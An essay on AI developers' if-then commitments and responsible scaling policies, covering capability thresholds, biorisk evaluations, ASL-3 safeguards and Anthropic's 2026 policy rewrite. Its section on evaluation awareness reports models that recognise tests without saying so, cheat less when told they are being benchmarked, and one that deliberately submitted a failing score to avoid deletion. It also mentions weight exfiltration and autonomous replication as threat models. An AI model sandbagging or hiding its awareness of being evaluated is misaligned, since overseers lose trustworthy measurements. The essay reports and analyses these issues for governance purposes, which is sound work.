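# If-then commitments: dangerous-capability evaluations as triggers for AI safety measures

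## What an if-then commitment is and where the idea came from

An if-then commitment is a promise or a rule about AI models that may not exist yet. If a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability, its developer must have specified protections in place before releasing the model or developing it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a typical example. If a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer tightens its security, controls how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time. These commitments are a key part of safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies set out how they will manage severe risks.

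The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers the "then". Developers test for it with dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do a specified harmful thing or help someone do it. The required protections are called safeguards. Some limit what users can get out of a model, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its refusals. If the safeguards aren't ready, the fallback is a pause, in which the developer stops deploying a model, or stops building more capable ones, until they are.

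### The proposal of September 2023

The general scheme comes from ARC Evals, a nonprofit group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Its post of 26 September 2023, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, gave a name to a developer's written set of if-then commitments. An RSP states what level of capability the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models, or making them more capable, until those protections improve. "Scaling" here covered better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well as bigger training runs.

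ARC Evals said a good responsible scaling policy (RSP) should have five components. Limits are the specific observations that would show that further scaling is, or might well be, unsafe. Protections are the measures the developer currently needs to contain catastrophic risk, and evaluation is the procedure for catching early warning signs promptly. Response covers whether the developer is prepared to pause if capabilities pass the limits and protections can't improve fast enough. Accountability covers how the developer makes sure it follows the policy, how outsiders can check, and how it avoids changing the policy hastily or out of public view.

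In one illustration, a model can walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps of making a bioweapon. The developer must then be nearly certain that no user, inside or outside the company, can get that help, and must have security good enough that no malicious actor can steal the weights. If it can't meet the first condition, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it can't meet the second, it must lock down the weights as far as possible and build no more models with such capabilities until its security improves.

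The second illustration was "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of an AI system to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles. ARC Evals imagined computer worms, perhaps in millions of copies, that spread by deceiving people as well as by exploiting software. The developer's security must stop outsiders from stealing the weights and possibly stop the model from smuggling them out. If the ability appears before this security is in place, the developer confines the model to extremely secure settings, pauses, or does both. For still worse capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, ARC Evals thought a developer might commit in its RSP to an indefinite pause.

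Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published the first policy of this kind a week earlier. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of required safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable, loosely modelled on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Claude appeared to be at ASL-2 at the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show low-level autonomy. Anthropic acknowledged that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to put the required safeguards in place. It credited ARC Evals with originating the framework.

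### Karnofsky, and where the phrase came from

ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with much of the intellectual content, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky had co-founded and run Open Philanthropy, which *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk. As a visiting scholar, he later wrote a long primer explaining if-then commitments to a wider public, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published in September 2024. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies along these lines, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one. Karnofsky summarized the idea as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", with delay if needed.

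Karnofsky has a personal stake in the subject. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that he had joined Anthropic that January to work on its RSP. He is married to the company's president and had shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and in 2023 he disclosed a financial interest in both companies through his wife. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he says he began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, which is roughly when the Carnegie essay came out. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, names him as the leader of the 2026 rewrite, which moved away from the implied promise to pause alone.

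His arguments can be judged without considering any of this, and some of them are inconvenient for his employer. In the Carnegie essay, for example, he argues that governments should regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. His account of what RSPs were for needs more care. He gave the fullest version in 2026, while defending a change he had pushed for, so the 2023 texts are better evidence wherever they cover the same point.

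In his acknowledgements, he credits the phrase to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and some twenty co-authors released in October 2023, weeks after the ARC Evals post. The paper urged major AI companies to promptly lay out if-then commitments, which it defined as "specific safety measures they will take if specific red-line capabilities are found". The commitments were to be detailed, open to independent scrutiny, and in force only "to bridge the time until regulations are in place". They were a stopgap in a much more demanding plan, which also called on governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to pause it in response to worrying capabilities.

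### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on a date

The main argument for making the commitment conditional is political. In 2023 some people thought AI could soon be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium, while others thought it was too early to worry. Both camps can accept a conditional rule because it contains no date or probability. Those who are worried expect a model to cross the threshold soon and the rule to then bring strong safeguards or a halt, while those who are not worried expect to pay for some testing and little else. A revised version of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, applied the same reasoning to law. It called for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows.

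The argument assumes, as METR noted, that "the evaluations are sufficiently accurate." If tests miss a dangerous ability, people who gave up on a moratorium get nothing in return. Repeated false alarms would burden people who expected the rule to affect them little, when there is no danger to guard against. ARC Evals admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that avoid both errors.

Missed capabilities are the better documented problem. Bengio and colleagues wrote that evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. A model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting, or after its developer improves it. They concluded that any decision based on a negative result needs a large safety margin. That seems right, but under an if-then commitment, a wider margin will also restrict harmless models more often. *What's up with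 "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2023), a dialogue between two people working on AI safety, raises the stranger worry of "AIs messing with your evaluations". It suggests first testing whether a model is capable of such interference, which is probably easier than preventing it.

Karnofsky conceded part of this in the Carnegie Endowment essay, writing that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and that people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework conservative enough. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work that included a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the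 "grey zone", and he now thinks the 2023 language overestimated how much the world would learn from evaluations.

An inconclusive test brings back the disagreement that the conditional rule was designed to avoid. Someone who wants proof of safety will treat the threshold as crossed, while someone who wants proof of danger will not. An if-then commitment therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof, and two people can agree to the same "if" while holding opposite views on that. In May 2025 Anthropic took the cautious reading, which required safeguards it was able to put in place. It is much less clear that a company would read the evidence the same way if doing so required a long pause.

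### The dispute over pausing

Some of the strongest objections in October 2023 came from people worried about AI risk, the group to whom a conditional rule was supposed to offer a quicker route to caution. Much of the debate took place on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, in the weeks before the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The reading list that elifland (2023) compiled there, in *Responsible Scaling Policies*, includes the post "RSPs are pauses done right", whose title became the supporters' slogan. Its author worked at Anthropic and had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP). He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and should write that condition into an RSP and press companies and governments to adopt it. In his view, a call to "pause" was too vague for a government to enact, and companies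 would more readily give up possible future gains than existing revenue.

Critics objected that under an RSP, development continues by default until a test shows danger. *Taking control* (2023), a report written for the summit, called "responsible scaling" and other voluntary commitments insufficient and said that advanced AI developers should supply affirmative evidence of safety. Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, expected the framework to do harm by default and proposed building on established risk management practice from other industries. Critics also objected to the name because it seemed to grant that the scaling was responsible. Habryka and Greenblatt discussed "Scaling Policies" as a substitute.

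Some people also worried that governments would accept the companies' own scheme and do nothing more. One reply to Christiano's contribution to the debate called this regulatory capture and predicted that RSPs would create a perception of safety while diverting effort from laws that might prevent harm.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, denied that voluntary policies could replace regulation and said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made regulation harder. He granted that the safest course in an ideal world was to pause immediately. He did not extend this to a pause on large training runs in the West alone, because chip production would continue and development might move to laxer jurisdictions. He guessed that very good responsible scaling policies (RSPs) could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. But he thought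 it reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is not "responsible", and he allowed that the name might be wrong. Karnofsky took a similar position. He wrote that the world would pause now if it were up to him, but he backed RSPs because he saw a much broader coalition for pausing under stated conditions than for pausing at once.

On 26 October 2023 ARC Evals (now METR) edited its post because readers worried that it presented responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause if the world could reliably achieve one. In the revised paragraph, it wrote that "voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It added in a footnote that views on pausing varied within the organisation.

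Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the proposal. He lists its aims as making companies work urgently on safeguards, trying out practices that regulation could later require, and building agreement about the risks. The 2023 post supports his account of the second aim, since it presents RSPs as practice for broader rules. But it also made readiness to pause part of one of its five components, and it included an escape clause in case less careful rivals pressed ahead. A reader could conclude either that pausing was central or that it wasn't, and many people evidently took the promise to pause at face value.

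The evidence on the political question is mixed so far. Karnofsky reports that a requirement to have something like an RSP is a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing, and that no regulation has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses. So the voluntary policies did not prevent legislation, but the legislation that followed requires little more than companies had already offered. No one knows whether a campaign for an immediate slowdown would have achieved more. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were still arguing about it in 2026. One told a critic of the 2023 strategy that the critic's view of RSPs had "aged better than mine", while Karnofsky replied that the lack of political will was an even stronger argument against the movement to pause now.

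In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that developers must improve their models more slowly so that prevention has time to keep up.

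## How an evaluation result becomes a trigger

Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay works through one commitment in detail, which addresses the danger that an AI model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. Anyone with access to a model that could replace the expert would no longer need that expertise. Karnofsky sets the capability threshold where the model's advice gives a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

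In his notes he gives rough numbers for this. The actor probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. A "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 per cent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic as one reference point.

### From the ideal experiment to the question set

One experiment would come close to settling whether a model has crossed this threshold. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise, give them basic equipment and the model, and ask them to make and release a weapon. A control group would have search engines and textbooks but no model. This experiment is too dangerous to run, so Karnofsky describes a range of substitutes.

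In the closest substitute, novices carry out laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, using a harmless organism in place of the dangerous one. This is slow and expensive. In another, a human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices over a chat program. This shows where in the process advice helps most, and researchers can turn the transcripts into questions for real models, but it doesn't measure any model's ability. The cheapest tests, and the most common when he wrote, are sets of questions about chemistry and biology.

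A question set is far easier than the dangerous task itself, so failing it is more informative than passing it. If a model can't answer questions about virology, that is good evidence that it can't coach a novice through months of laboratory work. Passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because a model may know the textbook material and still be of little help when the novice's cell cultures keep dying.

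Easy tests reassure developers only as long as models fail them. To prepare for when models pass them, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes designing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. Test designers could then build cheaper tests of abilities that a model would need to pass the hard one.

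A model that passed a limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability in real conditions, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky wrote that the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the ability is present and act accordingly, even if the safeguards are costly.

### Elicitation and the buffer

A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the testers got its best performance. Trying to get that performance is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools or further training. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on a weapons test even though it still has the knowledge. In its first responsible scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing models with close to its best elicitation techniques, because anyone who stole the weights could use such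 techniques too. Its definition of an ASL-3 model covered any dangerous ability that could be brought out by further work costing less than 1 per cent of the original training. Retraining on that budget can almost certainly remove refusals, so they probably didn't affect whether a model qualified as ASL-3.

Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities. A model may pass a test because its training data included very similar problems, so designers try to keep their tests off the public web.

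An elicitation result applies only to the model as it was on the day of the test, and developers keep training. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when tests suggest that the threshold is fairly near, without waiting for clear proof that a model has crossed it. Anthropic put figures on this in 2023 by promising to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model would have taken to train without improvements in method, so a better algorithm counts as extra computing power. Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

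Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the level of concern. Suppose a model narrowly avoids triggering a test. Training can continue until effective compute has grown fourfold, when the next test is due. That test should trigger, and effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model reached the level of concern. The sixfold figure was a target. Nobody had yet built a model at that level, so Anthropic could only estimate how far below it a given test score was.

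### Biology, where the threshold came into play

By 2025 Anthropic had reworded its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons to cover models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in making, acquiring or using such weapons. The buffer below the threshold had become a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the stricter safeguards were also mandatory for any model the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

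Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold, but it could not conclude the same about Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did better on tasks related to acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold.

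Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed the capability threshold. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company kept the option of removing the safeguards if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

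That September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) set out more of the evidence. Within a year, Claude had gone from trailing world-class experts on a test of virology troubleshooting to comfortably beating them. Anthropic had also given people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. The plans written with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures.

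There was much less evidence from laboratory work. In a 2024 pilot with eight participants, Anthropic saw no sign that an earlier version of Claude helped. All the participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well at the fairly basic tasks, so it was unclear whether the models were useless or the tasks were too easy. Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio.

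Both organisations funded the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). It ran between June and August 2025 and was close to the approximate experiment Karnofsky had described. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the filters for dangerous content turned off.

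Nobody taught the participants laboratory technique or gave them a protocol, so they had to work out the methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The tasks modelled reverse genetics, building a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

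| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the group with AI models did lead at 21 of the 22 individual steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest decrease in the likelihood of success to more than a doubling.

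The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19 and 40 per cent, but the tasks proved far harder. They later calculated that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants may also have got less help from the models than practised users would. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers warned against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

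The trial was too imprecise to show whether the success rate with AI access would reach Karnofsky's figure of 10 per cent. From their model, the researchers estimated that rate, for the three core tasks together, at between 0.69 and 2.35 times the rate without AI. Since the internet group's rate was 6.6 per cent, that implies a range of about 5 to 15 per cent. The comparison is loose in any case, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. It also gave people only 156 hours, while Karnofsky's imagined attacker has six months.

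The trial was also out of date when it was published. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models while it was running, and the researchers added them partway through. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Recruiting people, growing cells and checking results take longer than a developer's release schedule allows. The delay weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If an old model had clearly helped novices, its successors probably would too, but its failure to help is only weak evidence about what they can do.

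Six days after the paper's date, Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", much like Karnofsky's grey zone. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, and the slower studies that might have settled the matter finished only after more powerful models were available. The company kept its safeguards on. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but it conceded that its uncertainty weakened the case for action.

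### Are the thresholds too vague?

In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Campos objected that the policies defined thresholds by what a model could do but never said how much risk was acceptable. Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that if it did happen, nobody could tell whether the cause was bad risk management or bad luck.

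He made a similar complaint about an example from ARC Evals, which set its bioweapons threshold at the point where a model could make the majority of people with a life sciences degree as effective as specialists with PhDs. He asked why the threshold was a majority, and whether it would be fine if the model could do this for only 10 per cent of them. He contrasted this with nuclear power, where American regulators require reactor designs to meet a calculated limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years. He wanted independent forecasters and risk experts to estimate, for example, the yearly chance that a particular state would steal an ASL-3 model, and to publish their methods.

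The charge of vagueness is largely fair, and Karnofsky accepted much of it in 2024. He noted that company thresholds depended on phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave a lot of room for interpretation once models start passing the easy tests. Anthropic also left later thresholds undefined for longer than it had promised. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) reports that the company committed in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 safeguards, the policy still contained no public definition of ASL-4, although Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

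A published estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack would have shown outsiders how much risk the company thought it was accepting. It could also have turned out to be wrong, whereas "significantly assist" is too vague to be tested that way. Numbers would not have solved all of these problems, because forecasters would have had to rely on evidence like the Hong trial, with its very wide range.

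By 2025 some critics were arguing that the triggers had, in effect, already been met. They imagined a developer that had promised in 2020 to pause if an AI showed what looked like deception, or pretended to share its makers' aims. They argued that models had since done these things or come close, so developers should act as if they had made that promise. In their view, a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if it doesn't meet the exact wording of a trigger. The critics had the benefit of hindsight, since they chose the wording of the 2020 promise after seeing what models did. But they identified a real risk that developers will renegotiate a seemingly clear threshold once a model gets near it.

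Defenders of if-then commitments can answer that the buffer is meant for acting under doubt. If safeguards become mandatory before anyone is sure that a model has crossed the threshold, the threshold's exact position matters less. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 supports them, because the company could act without settling what "significantly assist" meant once it admitted that it couldn't place Opus 4 safely below the threshold.

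The edge of the buffer is vague too. "Sufficiently far below" has no number attached, and the company decides what counts. Even the 2023 policy, with its sixfold margin, let Anthropic move the edge. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and investigate. If it then found that the test had been overly conservative and the model was not close to dangerous, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume. A provision like this is necessary because tests do give false alarms, but the company waiting to resume training would also judge the test.

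### Models that suspect a test

All of this assumes that a model's score reflects what it can do, which had become harder to take for granted by 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. It also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

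It is less clear how much suspicion changes behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied OpenAI's safety tests for AI agents and found that telling a model it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, shifted the results substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported tentative results from a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's cheating barely changed.

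Anthropic's audits of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complained that the company said little about how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

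Most of these findings concern how models behave, while a capability threshold depends on what they can do. Behavior affects the measurement of capability when a model deliberately scores below its ability. A low score on an easy test is the most useful evidence developers have, but it loses its value in that case. Anthropic's sixfold margin was meant to absorb growth between tests and does not protect against deliberate underperformance.

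## What the trigger sets off: safeguards, pauses and escape clauses

The ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic switched on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 had to protect against misuse by users and theft of the model weights.

### What ASL-3 produced

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate machine-learning models that read what users type and what Claude writes and block dangerous content. Anthropic had sketched the design in October 2024. The classifiers keep rescoring an answer as Claude generates it, so they can cut it off partway. A slower system reviews finished answers, using a simpler model to flag anything suspicious for a stronger one. Vetted users such as safety testers can get looser settings. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, staff retrain the classifiers against it.

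Anthropic later cited the classifiers as evidence that its policy had worked. It had developed them to comply with its own standard, at what it called a reasonable cost, and some other companies had since adopted similar filters for biological weapons.

The reliability of these safeguards is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that an automated system now finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to find them. That helps only if the company then fixes the weaknesses. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low". A developer can evidently wrongly believe for most of a year that a safeguard is fully in place.

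To prevent theft, the 2024 plans required several people to approve any access to the weights, allowed only trusted software on company machines, and included decoys such as fake weights to expose intruders. The safeguards Anthropic activated in 2025 also capped how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Weights are enormous files, so stealing them under such a cap takes a long time, which gives defenders a chance to notice. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that by September 2026 Anthropic had also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

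The security standard was never meant to stop highly sophisticated insiders working under state pressure. On 14 May 2025, about a week before the standard took effect, Anthropic widened this exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders in general and anyone a state had compromised, and called the change a minor revision. The change mattered because employees have the easiest access to the weights, but a standard that stops ordinary criminals is still worth having.

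### The pause and its exception

GovAI reads Anthropic's first policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if models reached the next level before adequate protections were in place. The second version, of October 2024, kept what the company called its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

All of these texts had an escape clause, but some were broader than others. ARC Evals had allowed for an exception if less careful rivals pressed ahead. Anthropic's 2023 version was narrower. It covered an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic promised to consult governments before loosening anything. The 2024 version dropped the emergency condition. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another leading developer passed a capability threshold, or was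 about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

By late 2024, the exception covered something close to ordinary competition. A promise to pause unless a rival is careless is much weaker when there are several rivals and no agreement on what counts as careless.

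### How version 3.0 dropped the promise

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

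This argument alone doesn't justify the rewrite, because the 2024 escape clause already covered reckless rivals. Anthropic could have kept the promise and invoked the clause if needed.

Anthropic also said in the announcement that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The think tank RAND grades the security of model weights on a scale whose top level, SL5, would stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers. RAND called that level "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. Another reason was Anthropic's judgment that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and cared more about competitiveness. Its inconclusive biology tests had not strengthened its case.

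Under ARC Evals' original logic, a developer that can't achieve the required security has a reason to stop. It has a reason to drop its promise instead only if stopping when others don't would do no good, so the case for version 3.0 depends heavily on the claim about rivals.

Companies can also be tempted to avoid a trigger's burdensome requirements. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher AI Safety Levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. A company could instead decide that doubtful evidence falls short of the threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.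 But such a subjective judgement would have come under great pressure if it had determined whether the company could continue training.

Version 3.0 splits the old "then" into what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally." Its plans and recommendations can differ widely. For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt protections that would hold against well-resourced attackers, probably at around RAND's fourth security level. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.

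Two kinds of document replaced the pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which "are not hard commitments" and on which Anthropic grades itself. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe what the models can do, the safeguards against them and the remaining risk. If Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its competitors, it must say so in the report. If that argument is a major part of the justification, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve.

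Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that nobody else is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong safety case, and it must then match them. The old policy required Anthropic to stop unless rivals were careless, but the new one lets it continue unless it is well ahead or its rivals are all careful. The new policy therefore requires no delay in the most likely state of the race, where several companies are close together and some are more careful than others.

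Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four more times by July 2026. The April versions stated more clearly that the company could pause whenever it saw fit, and they gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no rule requires a pause.

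### Can a developer bind itself?

techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls the pause the one commitment in the 2023 policy that actually bound the company. Karnofsky replied to this kind of complaint in advance. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

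Karnofsky is right about the text, but the policy was valuable partly because of the impression it gave. Regulators, recruits and critics could give Anthropic credit for a pause it might one day have to make, and few of them would have taken the exceptions into account.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and in one area had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. The next version lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. It also downgraded the original threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, on the grounds that the ability did not call for ASL-3 after all. Each change has a sensible explanation. Together with the late change on insiders, they show that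 Anthropic took its rules seriously enough to check its own compliance, but eased some of them when they became burdensome.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, takes such documents "seriously" but no longer "literally". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that the wording misses. He would still like them to honour a threshold when they think a crossing shouldn't count, "because that is what commitments are for". He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for it, especially when a release is pending.

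One of Mowshowitz's examples is the threshold for new biological weapons, which Anthropic rewrote in May 2026. It used to cover any model that significantly helped capable teams. It now covers a model that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists, and Mowshowitz worries that this leaves out other routes to the same weapon. But the new version is stricter in one respect, because it counts weapons about as destructive as Covid-19, while the old version required far greater damage.

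Mowshowitz also changed his mind about the Risk Reports. He had been sceptical, but he found that Anthropic disclosed a good deal in the August 2026 edition that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Publication makes it harder for a company to backslide unnoticed and gives it more to lose by breaking a promise. A company under enough pressure can still break one, and the pause was always the promise most likely to come under such pressure.

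### The AI research threshold

The new policy soon faced a serious test over its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research, which could bring every other danger forward. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can reach this threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or the company could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, where automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

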